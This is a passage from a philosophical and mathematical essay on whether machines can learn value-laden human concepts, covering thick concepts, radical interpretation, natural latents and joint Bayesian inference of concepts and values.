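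The main evidence for shapelessness is that people have struggled to say what the many ways of being cruel have in common without relying on their understanding of "cruel". This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can follow a pattern they can't describe, as they do when they recognise faces. People also used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew about H2O, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a thick concept might likewise match a descriptive pattern that is no part of the word's meaning. Shapelessness can be at least partly tested by experiment, since it would be false for a concept if a learner could predict how insiders would classify new cases using only descriptive similarities to old ones.

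Such an experiment would be easy to misread, because an outsider can describe a community's values as facts. An anthropologist might record whom the villagers praise, what they resent and which excuses they accept, and then correctly predict what they will call cruel. The anthropologist would still have learned the villagers' values along with the concept, as facts about the villagers.

McDowell's argument requires the outsider to grasp the community's outlook, but not to share it. An atheist can know what believers will call blasphemous. People who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" tend to avoid it even in denials and questions, such as "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", which suggests that they understand what it conveys. The argument therefore supports the second dependency as a claim about knowledge, not about motivation.

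### Separating description from evaluation

McDowell argued against non-cognitivism, the view that ethical judgements express attitudes and don't state facts. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, describes how McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of what it takes to follow a rule. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that the argument relies on too strong an assumption about what non-cognitivists have to believe. Someone can hold that a thick concept has separate descriptive and evaluative parts while agreeing that the descriptive part alone doesn't determine where the concept applies.

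Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka developed a view of this kind in 2009. They suggest that calling a distribution of goods "just" means roughly that it is good and that it has some properties, not specified by the concept, that make any distribution with them good. An outsider who understands only the descriptive part knows that the concept applies to distributions. To know which ones, the outsider must also learn which properties make a distribution good, or at least which properties the insiders think do.

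Their analysis of courage uses evaluation twice. A courageous act is good, and it is good because it involves accepting harm or a risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm. Running into a burning house to save a child fits this description, but doing it to save a newspaper probably doesn't. We can't tell the two cases apart without a view about how much children and newspapers are worth.

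Stephan Burton's earlier proposal also allows for context. It holds that a selfish act is bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first. Putting one's own benefit ahead of the same benefit for each of two other people may not be selfish, but putting it ahead of the same benefit for each of seven might be. The general description "puts oneself first" covers both cases, so the outsider can't tell from it where selfishness begins.

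These replies may succeed against McDowell, but the second dependency remains. A learner needs the evaluation to find the concept's boundary, whether the evaluation is a separate part of the concept or fused with the description. If Elstein and Hurka are right, though, a machine could learn the general form of "just" or "courageous" first and fill in the values later, much as the formal definitions of harm let a user supply a utility function.

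Views on which a description is enough to determine whether a value-laden concept applies pose a more serious challenge to the second dependency. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If so, a machine could learn "rude" from facts about offence and respect. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, anyone who sees an overt sexual display must call it lewd and thereby condemn it, even if they see nothing wrong with such displays. But a word can be accurate even when someone refuses to use it, just as dried plums are prunes even if the person eating them won't say "prune".

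Some philosophers accordingly hold that the evaluation belongs to how people use thick words and doesn't affect what the words are true of. On this view, "chaste" applies to people who show a certain kind of sexual restraint, whether or not the restraint is good. This is fairly plausible for "chaste" and "lewd", which a machine could perhaps learn to apply without knowing who approves of what. It is less plausible for "courageous", because of the newspaper example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these views can still allow the description to include evaluations, such as the judgement that a goal is worth a risk. The strength of the second dependency probably varies from word to word.

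### Neither parent nor child

In the cases so far, a learner could in principle study the values first. McDowell and David Wiggins consider a closer relationship, in which a property and a certain response to it can only be understood together. *Projection and Truth in Ethics* (McDowell, 1988) illustrates this with the example of being funny.

Simon Blackburn offered two ways to think about properties like being funny. Either they are the parents of our sentiments, so that we are amused because we detect something funny that was there anyway, or they are the children of our sentiments, and we call things funny because we project our amusement onto them. McDowell thinks projection may work for disgust, because we can identify nausea without having the concept "disgusting" and so can explain the concept in terms of the feeling.

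This is harder to do for "funny". The response has to be amusement rather than just laughter, since people also laugh from embarrassment, and perhaps we can only define amusement as finding something funny. If so, we can't explain either funniness or amusement by first identifying the other. McDowell calls them siblings. Wiggins similarly describes psychological states and their objects as "equal and reciprocal partners". Philosophers call this a no-priority view.

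Rossi and Tappolet accept a view of this kind and state the connection as follows:

x is admirable if and only if admiration is an appropriate response to x.

They use "appropriate" to mean accurate, so admiration is appropriate when its object really is admirable. They admit that this is circular. Their defence, taken from Wiggins, is that the statement is meant to show how two concepts we already have fit together, not to break "admirable" down into simpler concepts. On this view, it also makes a substantive point about knowledge, which is that we have nothing more fundamental to consult than our own admiration when we want to find out whether someone is admirable.

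McDowell gives a different reason for thinking the circle isn't vicious. We can criticise a judgement about what is funny by using other things we understand about humour, without first ranking people's senses of humour by some outside standard. In ethics, too, we can examine one concept using others, and no single verdict is immune to criticism. Blackburn objected that this avoids explaining how such verdicts fit into the world as we otherwise understand it. McDowell agrees that an explanation would be good to have, but expects that it could explain the sentiment and the property together.

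These defences work for people who already have the concepts. Suppose instead that someone tells us that a person is "dravable" if and only if "dravation" is an appropriate response to them. We learn that the two words are related but not what either means, because the statement would be equally true if "dravation" meant envy or pity. A machine that had only statements like this could not learn the concepts from them.

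Children evidently get past this point, since they learn what is funny. McDowell suggests that learning to tell amusement from other kinds of laughter may be the same as coming to find some things funny. If he is right, children acquire both concepts at once. They can do so because they have much more than definitions to learn from, including their own laughter, other people's laughter and thousands of jokes that worked or didn't. A machine may have no inclination to laugh, but it can observe when people laugh and what they say about it.

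Raw responses need some correction, because people admire frauds and laugh at things that later embarrass them. Rossi and Tappolet, following Hume, suggest comparing our responses over time and with other people's. They also suggest discounting responses formed under conditions likely to interfere, such as being too close to someone to judge them fairly. This gives a learner more evidence, but the learner must also know which conditions interfere.

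### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson's problem of radical interpretation has the same structure as the circle, with beliefs and meanings in place of values and concepts. Suppose Karl sees a lion and shouts "Ionlay!" If we knew the word meant "lion", we could infer that he believes a lion is nearby. If we knew he believed this, we could guess what the word meant. If we know neither, the word might equally well mean "hyena", and Karl might have mistaken the lion for one.

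Davidson starts from evidence that doesn't presuppose knowing what a speaker means or believes. We can often tell that a speaker accepts a sentence as true before we know what the sentence means. In a passage that *A New Approach to Charity* quotes, Davidson argues that an interpreter can use this attitude as basic evidence "without circularity". The interpreter then looks for meanings and beliefs together and prefers interpretations on which the speaker is mostly right. Philosophers call this preference the principle of charity.

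Suppose Karl shouts "Ionlay!" on twenty occasions, nineteen times at a lion and once at a large dog at dusk. He has made one understandable mistake if the word means "lion", and twenty mistakes if it means "hyena". An interpreter starts out knowing neither what Karl believes nor what his word means, but the principle of charity clearly favours the interpretation on which it means "lion" and he was wrong once.

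Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, adds desires to the problem. We know every physical fact about a person, Karl, including his history and how he would behave in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind. We want to know what he believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean. Lewis proposes six principles that a correct interpretation should satisfy as well as possible.

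| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what we would if we had lived his life |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does |
| Truthfulness | Karl tries to say only what is true in his language, and expects the same of those he talks to |
| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules yields the meanings of all Karl's sentences |
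| Manifestation | Karl's dispositions to speak normally reveal his beliefs, unless he has a reason to hide them |
| Triangle | Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Rationalization connects Karl's mind to his behaviour. If his arm goes up, we must attribute to him beliefs and desires that gave raising it the highest expected utility of anything he could have done. Many combinations of beliefs and desires meet this condition. He might be greeting a friend, or he might believe that raising his arm prevents earthquakes. Charity counts against attributing the earthquake belief unless something in his life would have led him to it.

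Truthfulness connects Karl's attitudes to his words. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, then Karl should want to avoid shouting it when there is no lion, and should believe there is one when he hears others shout it. Generativity excludes interpretations that assign meanings to sentences one by one, without a system. The triangle principle prevents us from saying that Karl believes in lions when we describe him in English but not when we translate what he says. Lewis thinks manifestation may be redundant, because a truthful, rational speaker will normally reveal his beliefs anyway.

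The principle of charity does much to constrain how we interpret Karl, and it depends on our own values. Lewis's more careful version requires some shared way of learning from evidence that would lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his. It also requires some shared set of basic values that, combined with each person's beliefs, would yield that person's desires, though only roughly, since upbringing can change basic values and Karl may have learned to like raw eel. Lewis concedes that this means judging Karl by our own opinion of what he ought to want, but sees no sense in using an opinion we don't hold.

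A human interpreter already has those values, but a machine's designers would have to provide a substitute, perhaps as prior probabilities or from evidence about many other people. Lewis's solution therefore doesn't show how to learn values starting from none. It does suggest that a rough idea of what people in general want could help a machine find out what Karl wants, which is a much smaller assumption than knowing Karl's values in advance.

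Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, makes evidence about other people part of the method for interpreting one person, Karl. He compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. In a normal calculator of that model, a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state causes. In the defective one, the same state has different effects, but we still say it has that number in the register, because we interpret all calculators of that model together. Lewis thinks we should likewise choose the interpretation that works best for people like Karl generally. This gives the interpreter far more evidence, but it could lead to mistakes about someone who is unusual.

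Lewis describes several ways to solve the problem. One, based on Davidson's approach, starts with a charitable guess about Karl's attitudes, uses it to work out meanings, revises the attitudes, and repeats until nothing changes. Lewis prefers to settle all the attitudes first, treating speech as just more behaviour, and then find the meanings. A third option is to try every complete interpretation and keep those that fit best. He considers the choice a side issue because he is asking how the physical facts determine facts about the mind, not how a real investigator could discover them. A real investigator has limited time and sees only a small part of what Karl does, so a machine might not be able to find the answer even if Lewis is right that the facts determine one.

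### Defining several terms at once

Lewis could treat belief, desire and meaning together because he had already worked out how to define several terms by their relations to one another. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) illustrates the method with a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room.

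A detective tells a story about X, Y and Z to a room of people who have never heard of them, and describes each partly in terms of the others. The audience still understands the story because it also contains words they already know, such as "attic" and "bomb". If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

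Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, states the method generally. Write the whole theory as one long sentence T[t₁, …, tₙ], where t₁ to tₙ are the new terms. Replace each new term with a variable, which gives T[x₁, …, xₙ], a formula containing only words we understood beforehand. Then define the new terms all at once:

(t₁, …, tₙ) = the one sequence (x₁, …, xₙ) for which T[x₁, …, xₙ] is true

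No new term appears on the right-hand side, so the definition isn't circular, even though the theory describes each new thing by its relations to the others. The old words only have to be ones we already understand, whether or not they are about things we can observe.

The definition works if exactly one sequence fits. If none fits, the terms name nothing, as with "phlogiston", the supposed substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Lewis says the same is true if more than one fits, because a role that two people fill has no single occupant. He allows for small mistakes. If the detective said Y went to the attic at 11:17 and Y actually went at 11:37, the names should still refer to the people who come closest to fitting the story, provided they come close enough and nobody else comes equally close.

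How much the theory includes affects both kinds of failure. Suppose the detective had said only that X, Y and Z all knew each other. Countless trios would fit, so we couldn't tell who the murderers were. Each added detail reduces the risk that several trios will fit but increases the risk that none will. The designers of a machine that infers concepts and values together face the same trade-off when they add assumptions about how people think and choose.

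Suppose a person values the happiness of ghosts. Nothing fits the person's theory of ghosts, so better inference can't find what "ghost" refers to. The machine could still learn what the person believes about ghosts, just as historians can explain what chemists believed about phlogiston.

### When several interpretations fit

W. V. Quine doubted that interpretation has a single right answer. In his best-known example, a linguist hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so pointing won't settle which is meant. Asking questions won't either, because the linguist has to translate the questions too, and can adjust the translation of words like "same" to fit any of the three. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy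 of Translation and Radical Interpretation* states the general conclusion that there can never be one uniquely correct way of determining what someone means and believes.

Lewis accepts part of this. He agrees that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't determine what individual words mean, at least if generativity is the only other constraint. He also agrees that different compromises may be equally good when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly. One of his examples is the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

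But Lewis refuses to accept that two interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes, what he wants or when his sentences are true. He writes that a proof that this could happen would only show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He calls this a credo, and it is weak as an argument. It is also little help to someone building a machine, which can use only the constraints its designers have thought of and the evidence it has.

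If several interpretations tie for best, Lewis suggests that we could credit Karl only with the attitudes they all share, or with every attitude that any of them includes. A cautious machine would do better with the first option, because the second could give Karl both a desire to keep his old house and a desire to demolish it, leaving the machine no basis for choosing between them.

Quine's rabbit example is less worrying for value learning than for theories of meaning. A garden has no rabbits exactly when it has no undetached rabbit parts, so someone who wants either outcome will be satisfied by the other. It matters much more whether someone refuses vodka because they believe it is poisonous or only because they dislike the taste, since that determines whether they would mind it in a punch that hides the taste.

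### A test with pairs of equations

We used two pairs of equations earlier to show why mutual dependence need not block learning. Adding a third pair gives us a more general test. Let c stand for where someone draws the boundary of a concept and v for what they care about, and pretend each is a single number. In every row below, the first equation gives c in terms of v and the second gives v in terms of c, so all three pairs are circular.

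| Equations | Solutions | Detective's story |
|---|---|---|
| c = v/2 + 1 and v = c/2 + 1 | One: c = 2, v = 2 | One trio fits |
| c = v and v = c | Infinitely many | Many trios fit |
| c = v + 1 and v = c | None | No trio fits |

The last pair has no solution, because substituting its second equation into its first gives c = c + 1. All three pairs have the same circular form, so circularity can't be what makes the second and third fail. Whether a pair fails depends on how many solutions it has.

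The second pair is like the statement about being dravable. Its two equations give the same information, so knowing both is no better than knowing one. A single fact from outside the circle, such as v = 3, would be enough to solve them. People's laughter provides such facts for "funny", and the sentences Karl accepts as true provide them in Davidson's problem.

Having many solutions can also be harmless. If a decision depends only on c − v, every solution of the second pair gives the same decision, because c − v is always 0. Lewis, for example, measures the strength of Karl's desires with numbers whose zero and unit are arbitrary. Doubling all the numbers gives a numerically different solution, but Karl still has the same preferences and makes the same choices.

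The third pair corresponds to constraints that conflict, as they may for the compulsive thief. We could compromise by minimizing the sum of the squared errors in the two equations. This gives c − v = 1/2, which still allows infinitely many answers, such as c = 2.5 with v = 2, or c = 7.5 with v = 7. If we weight the squared error in the second equation three times as heavily, we get c − v = 1/4 instead. So someone has to decide how much each constraint matters, and even then the answer may not be unique.

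A circle with exactly one solution may still be sensitive to small errors. If we replace the first pair of equations with c = 0.99v + 1 and v = 0.99c + 1, the only solution is c = v = 100. If both constants should have been 1.01, the right answer is 101. In the original pair, the same error would have changed the answer only from 2 to 2.02. So when concepts and values depend very strongly on each other, small errors in the outside evidence can produce large errors in both.

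Mutual dependence is harmless, then, when constraints from outside the circle leave either one solution or several whose differences don't matter. Whether they matter depends on what people value, but the machine can often check this without reintroducing the circle, by using the candidate interpretations themselves. If the same action is best under all of them, it doesn't need to determine which is correct.

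Even if the possible interpretations of a person's values disagree, one action may be acceptable under all of them. Suppose a party guest refuses vodka, and the host asks a machine whether to add some to the guest's punch, which would hide the taste. If the guest thinks vodka is a poison, the guest would rate the plain punch 10 and the punch with vodka 0. If the guest only dislikes the taste, the plain punch might rate 9 and the punch with vodka 10. Assuming the two scales are comparable, the plain punch is at most 1 point worse for the guest than the alternative, while the punch with vodka could be 10 points worse. The machine can recommend the plain punch without finding out why the guest refuses vodka. But this comparison covers only the interpretations the machine has considered. If the guest is allergic to something in the plain punch and the machine has no concept of an allergy, it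 will make the same recommendation with the same confidence.

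## Mathematical theory: finding the concepts without the values

The machine that recommended the plain punch could compare interpretations only because it already had the concepts needed to state them. John Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, thinks a machine could learn most human concepts by studying the world, before it has learned much about what people want. If he is right, the second dependency, of concepts on values, does not hold for most concepts, so learning them is not circular.

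Wentworth grants that values affect which concepts people use. An alien who watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree. Wentworth compares this indifference to a lack of data. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it either, but they would soon recognise it as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere cold. On this view, values affect whether someone picks up a concept but don't change it into a slightly different one, because no natural concept is almost but not quite "tree". In a reply under the critical post *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth says the claim is about a specific, discrete set of abstractions (summaries that keep the information useful for prediction and drop the rest) that are natural for agents in a given environment.

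### Choosing from a list

Suppose the world contains 1,000 kinds of situation, and a concept can be any way of sorting them into "yes" and "no". There are 2^1000 ways to do this, so a learner may have to ask about all 1,000 kinds. Now suppose that only a million of these sortings are natural, and that the learner already has a list of them. If each question rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 questions are enough, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Nobody has counted the natural concepts, so the million is only an illustration, but a list a thousand times longer would need only ten more questions.

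The answers would still reveal something about people's values, since values affect which item on the list people use. But 20 bits is very little information, and the learner wouldn't need a detailed theory of human values to make sense of it.

Children seem to learn words in roughly this way. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. This suggests that people share a fairly short list of candidate meanings. It is weaker evidence that a machine would have the same list, because people also have similar brains and needs.

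### Natural latents

To support the claim that the list doesn't depend on values, someone has to explain what puts a concept on it without mentioning what anyone wants. Wentworth and Lorell propose a test that uses only probabilities. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

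Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once we know Λ, neither part gives us any more information about the other. Redundancy means that we can work out Λ from either part alone.

An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), introduces the idea with two drawings. Alice covers a sheet of paper with random green and purple lines. She sends Bob a copy without the purple lines, and he adds random purple lines of his own. We can test three candidates for a natural latent over the two finished drawings.

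| Candidate | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The green lines | Yes | Yes |
| Every line in Alice's picture | Yes | No, because Bob's picture doesn't show her purple lines |
| The number of green lines | No, because the pictures also share the positions of the lines | Yes |

Only the green lines pass both tests. Alice's whole picture contains too much, and the number of green lines contains too little.

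Few things outside such games pass exactly, but temperature comes close. In a gas at equilibrium, we get nearly the same temperature from measuring any reasonably large chunk. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk tells us almost nothing about their motion in a distant one.

Wentworth's annual account of this research, *The Plan* (2025), explains why the observer's mind hardly matters for a gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds. After a short time, the only useful information about the gas is its total energy, its volume and the number of molecules. Even someone who cared only about where one molecule would end up could do no better than use these three numbers.

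### When two agents' concepts match

Suppose a person and a machine each have a model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, with latent variables Λ_P and Λ_M respectively. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the person and the machine divide the world into the same parts and give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that each agent's latent variables satisfy mediation, which means the variables fully explain whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common.

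Under these assumptions, the person can be certain that Λ_P is a function of Λ_M, whichever latent variables the machine uses, if and only if Λ_P is a natural latent. Anyone who knew the machine's variables could then calculate the person's, which is the kind of translation needed to solve the pointers problem.

For the "if" half of the proof, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_M, so Λ_M must contain all the information they share. We can work out Λ_P from either part alone, so it belongs to that shared information, and Λ_M must contain it. For the "only if" half, the machine could use X₁ itself as its latent variable. Mediation then holds trivially, because once we know X₁, learning it again gives us no new information about X₂. The machine could also use X₂, for the same reason. The person's variable is a function of the machine's in both cases only if we can work it out from X₁ alone and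 from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

In the drawing example, a machine might describe the pictures with strange variables, none of which represents "green lines". If those variables explain everything the pictures share, someone could still calculate the green lines from them.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine Carol flipping a coin in two batches of 1,000 flips. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The more common outcome in the first batch, heads or tails, is almost redundant, because we can nearly always guess it from the second batch. The uncertainty left after seeing the second batch averages 0.058 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at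 most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common outcome. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair.

Any given pair of parts has at most one exact natural latent, apart from relabelling. This gives some support to the idea of a discrete stock of concepts. But we can divide the world into pairs of parts in a huge number of ways, and the theorem doesn't limit how many different natural latents they produce, or how hard the translation is to find or compute.

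### "Harm", "person" and blood alcohol

The theorem applies only where a natural latent exists, and often none does, even approximately. Nobody has shown that "harm" or "person" is one. Alice's speech, face and habits may each be enough to show that she is a person, so some variable might pass the test when these are the parts. A frozen brain has no speech or habits, so the test can't be applied to it using the same parts. Someone would have to choose new parts, and the theorem doesn't determine which ones preserve the original concept.

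Even where a natural latent exists, a value-laden concept may be one of many ways of dividing it up. A driver's blood alcohol level is a good candidate for an approximate natural latent. We can estimate it from a breath or blood sample, and once we know the true level, we can learn little about an error in one test from an error in the other. A person and a machine that both predict the tests well should therefore be able to translate each other's measure of blood alcohol. But some countries set the limit for drivers at 0.05% and others at 0.08%. Both limits are equally easy to state in terms of the natural latent, and the choice between them depends on how people weigh the risk of a crash against the inconvenience of a stricter rule.

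If a natural latent has 20 possible values, there are 2^20 ways to sort them into "yes" and "no", again about a million. "Harm" could be one of these, so a machine might have a perfect variable for everything that happened to a patient and still have to learn from people which outcomes are harms. Wentworth could reply that the natural concept is the level of alcohol, and that "over the limit" is a convention that courts need. That seems right, but a machine deciding whether to give a guest the car keys also needs a yes or no.

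Recent work confirms that the theory has so far done little to explain value-laden concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* points out that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely discuss "friendship", "loyalty" or "goodness". The post proposes broader test cases, including "monogamy" and "consciousness", but doesn't yet work through them. One reader worried that even "chair" might fail. Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats are grouped together because one person can sit on them, which is different from what makes dogs a group. In *The Plan*, Wentworth calls natural latents a foothold and lists basic questions they leave open, such as how to find the laws relating high-level variables.

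### Choosing the questions

*Abstractions are not Natural* tries to show that two systems can form different concepts when only their goals differ. Both systems play on a 6 by 6 board of squares, each randomly black or white, and can move a cursor and flip the colour of the square under it. System A earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. System B earns points for black squares in the middle 4 by 4 and white squares around the rim. If both must use short programs, A will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while B will form "middle" and "rim".

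Wentworth replied that agents with narrow goals may use only a few of the natural abstractions, and that the hypothesis predicts convergence among agents whose goals require fairly general abilities. An agent can reason without natural abstractions, but Wentworth expects this to take exponentially more computation or data. The example is also limited because the board's squares start out random and independent, so no part of the board carries information about any other, and the only natural latent over two regions is a constant. The agents' concepts therefore come from their goals rather than from the board. The example is a poor guide to concepts such as "tree", but it may be a fair model of some concepts in law and etiquette.

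Sam Eisenstat developed a rival theory in which purposes have a more visible role. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains it through the analogy of an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a fixed list, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to keep the fetched pile small. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, so it helps to put differential equations in their own notebook. Eisenstat proved that if two people organise the same material almost perfectly by this standard, their notebooks approximately correspond. *A summary of Condensation* (2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

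Demski suggests thinking of the starting variables as "questions of interest to us". *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) adds that both theories assume the two agents already share a few of these variables. If nobody at a hospital's desk ever asks about hearing, the best set of notebooks may contain nothing on deafness. People's purposes therefore still enter at the start, through the list of questions. But this requirement is milder than the second dependency. A machine could know that patients ask about their hearing without knowing whether they would rather keep it, let alone how much they would give up to keep it.

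### Do concepts shift a little when values do?

The list is useful only if its items are clearly separate. One of Wentworth's readers doubted that they are, and gave the analogy of compressing a picture of a dog using only 100 colours. The best set of colours changes slightly if we measure errors differently or photograph the dog from another angle. The reader argued that concepts should likewise change slightly with small changes in an agent's values, senses or training.

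Wentworth answered with a different picture, in which points form six clumps. One algorithm may find all six, another may find only a top group and a bottom group, and a third may divide the points into left, middle and right. The boundaries they draw will differ a little, but we wouldn't expect a whole range of answers between "six clumps" and "one big clump".

The right analogy depends on whether there is empty space between the clumps. If the only animals were mice and elephants, we could draw the line between small and large anywhere from one kilogram to 50 kilograms without reclassifying any animal. Drivers' blood alcohol levels have no such gap, so even a small change in the legal limit reclassifies someone. "Person" has a dense clump of clear members, with a few disputed cases, such as frozen brains, outside it. Wentworth's answer therefore keeps the concept as a whole stable but lets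 its boundary move, and most of the disputes that motivate the second dependency are about the boundary. Wentworth treats the aeroplane case as people correcting a poor definition of a concept they already had, though it isn't obvious that landowners and pilots ever had the same concept.

Another reader pointed out that a natural summary may be too large for anyone to keep in mind, in which case people's values could determine what they leave out. Suppose the full summary has 50 numbers and people can track five. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose those five, so a learner would need about 21 more answers. That is still few, as long as people drop some numbers entirely and don't blend several into one.

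### Words that imply preferences

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, suspects that we can describe human concepts in general only as the products of how the human brain learns. One of Byrnes's examples is "contaminate", which implies someone with preferences. Chlorine makes tap water safer to drink, but it contaminates a fish tank. A chemist who measured the chlorine in both couldn't tell from that which was contaminated, because contamination depends on what someone wants the water for.

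Wentworth called this some of the most useful criticism in four years of work on the subject, and accepted part of it. Byrnes had also listed "behind", which implies a viewpoint, and "edge", which depends on how we process images. Wentworth thinks these concepts depend on having vision but not on having a human brain, since researchers who looked inside artificial networks trained on images found edge detectors early on. Wentworth largely conceded the point about "contaminate" and other value-laden words.

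"Honesty" may belong with them. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* asked whether someone who puts out poisoned bait for ants is being dishonest. The bait deceives the ants, but most people would hesitate to call this dishonest. The reader proposed that honesty applies only between agents who communicate. Another commenter, discussing ambushes in war, suggested that "dishonest" also expresses disapproval, so we hesitate to apply it to deception we think is justified. Both explanations fit these examples, but a machine considering a lie to protect someone could act differently depending on which one it followed.

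The list might also contain too many concepts of the right kind. Charlie Steiner argues in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* (2022) that people have several ways of talking about each other, each with its own abstraction called "human values". If one of these is natural, the others probably are too, and they could even form a continuum. For example, a smoker might buy cigarettes every day but say they want to quit, and long reflection might convince them that the pleasure is worth the risk. What the smoker chooses, what they say they want and what they would want after reflection are all useful for predicting people, but hiding the cigarettes would satisfy only some of them.

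*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, and that AI systems will tend to use the most natural one. The post tentatively suggests that this is a minimal latent, which its author describes in the comments as a model of what the various versions of human values have in common. But the three versions of the smoker's values share nothing about cigarettes. One commenter similarly objected that a machine would then learn something other than the values we want it to act on. Another asked what anyone could use the minimal model for, and the author answered that it would be a safe target for a machine to pursue, but gave no argument.

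In an earlier discussion, Wentworth gave a probability of at least 85% that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but was less sure about human values themselves, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures. If that is right, a machine could find "child", "pain" and "money" among the natural abstractions and still have to learn how people weigh them.

### Purposes as facts about the world

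Another reply to the difficulty about "contaminate" is that people and their purposes are part of the world, so a machine that models the world well enough will model them too. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrated this by putting both players on the same board. System A then has to predict which squares B will flip, and learning "middle" and "rim" helps it do so, even though these concepts are useless for A's own goal of a black top half.

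B's goal may even be a natural latent. A could work it out from any long game, and once A knows B's goal and habits, one game gives A no further information about another. Like the anthropologist among the villagers, a machine that watches people could learn how they use "harm" without sharing their aims. Machines that learn from text are well placed to do this because, as *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* notes, their environment consists mostly of things people have written.

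This answers the objection that a machine must already have human values before it can learn value-laden concepts. But to predict B, A has to work out from the same moves both which squares B treats alike and what B wants to do with them, so it no longer finds the concepts without the values. For concepts like "harm", the reply is therefore a form of joint inference, plus the claim that the world contains enough evidence for that inference to succeed.

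Wentworth accepts that an alien could form value-laden human concepts to understand people, but thinks it would probably have to model much of how people learn. A commenter on *The Plan* similarly suggests that "love" and "humour" may be natural concepts for human minds but less so for a machine built differently.

A shallower model can be accurate on every case seen so far and still fail on a new one. After watching a thousand games on a 6 by 6 board, A might conclude that B wants a black 4 by 4 square in the middle, or that B wants everything except the rim to be black. On that board, both goals cover the same 16 squares. On an 8 by 8 board, the second goal covers 36 squares, and A could not tell from the earlier games what B wants done with the extra 20.

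## Mathematical theory: inferring concepts and values together

Joint inference means estimating two unknowns from the same evidence at the same time, as system A had to do when it watched B play. If V stands for a person's values and C for the concepts the person uses, Bayes' rule gives

P(V, C | data) ∝ P(data | V, C) P(C | V) P(V)

P(V) is the prior probability of each set of values. P(C | V) is the probability of each concept for someone with those values. P(data | V, C) is the probability of the person's words or actions if they had those values and used that concept. The machine multiplies these three probabilities for every combination of V and C.

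The factor P(C | V) expresses the second dependency, so the machine can learn something about what a person cares about from where they draw a concept's boundary. It doesn't have to learn either values or concepts first, because P(C | V) P(V) and P(V | C) P(C) are two ways of writing the same joint probability. Rane and colleagues' model also uses a joint probability, over a person's rewards and the simplified picture they plan with.

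### A broken toy

Suppose a machine is helping Ana clear out her flat. It assigns probability 0.5 to her valuing tidiness (V1) and 0.5 to her valuing keepsakes (V2). She might use "rubbish" to mean "broken thing" (C1) or "thing without use or meaning to me" (C2). In the machine's model, people who value tidiness use C1 80% of the time, and people who value keepsakes use C2 80% of the time.

Ana says that her grandmother's broken toy is not rubbish. If by "rubbish" she means "broken thing", she would say this only by mistake, with a probability of 0.1. If she means "thing without use or meaning to me", the probability of her statement depends on whether the toy means anything to her. The machine sets it at 0.3 if she values tidiness and 0.9 if she values keepsakes.

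| Ana values | "Rubbish" means | Prior | Probability of her statement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidiness | Broken thing | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Tidiness | Thing without use or meaning to her | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Keepsakes | Broken thing | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Keepsakes | Thing without use or meaning to her | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

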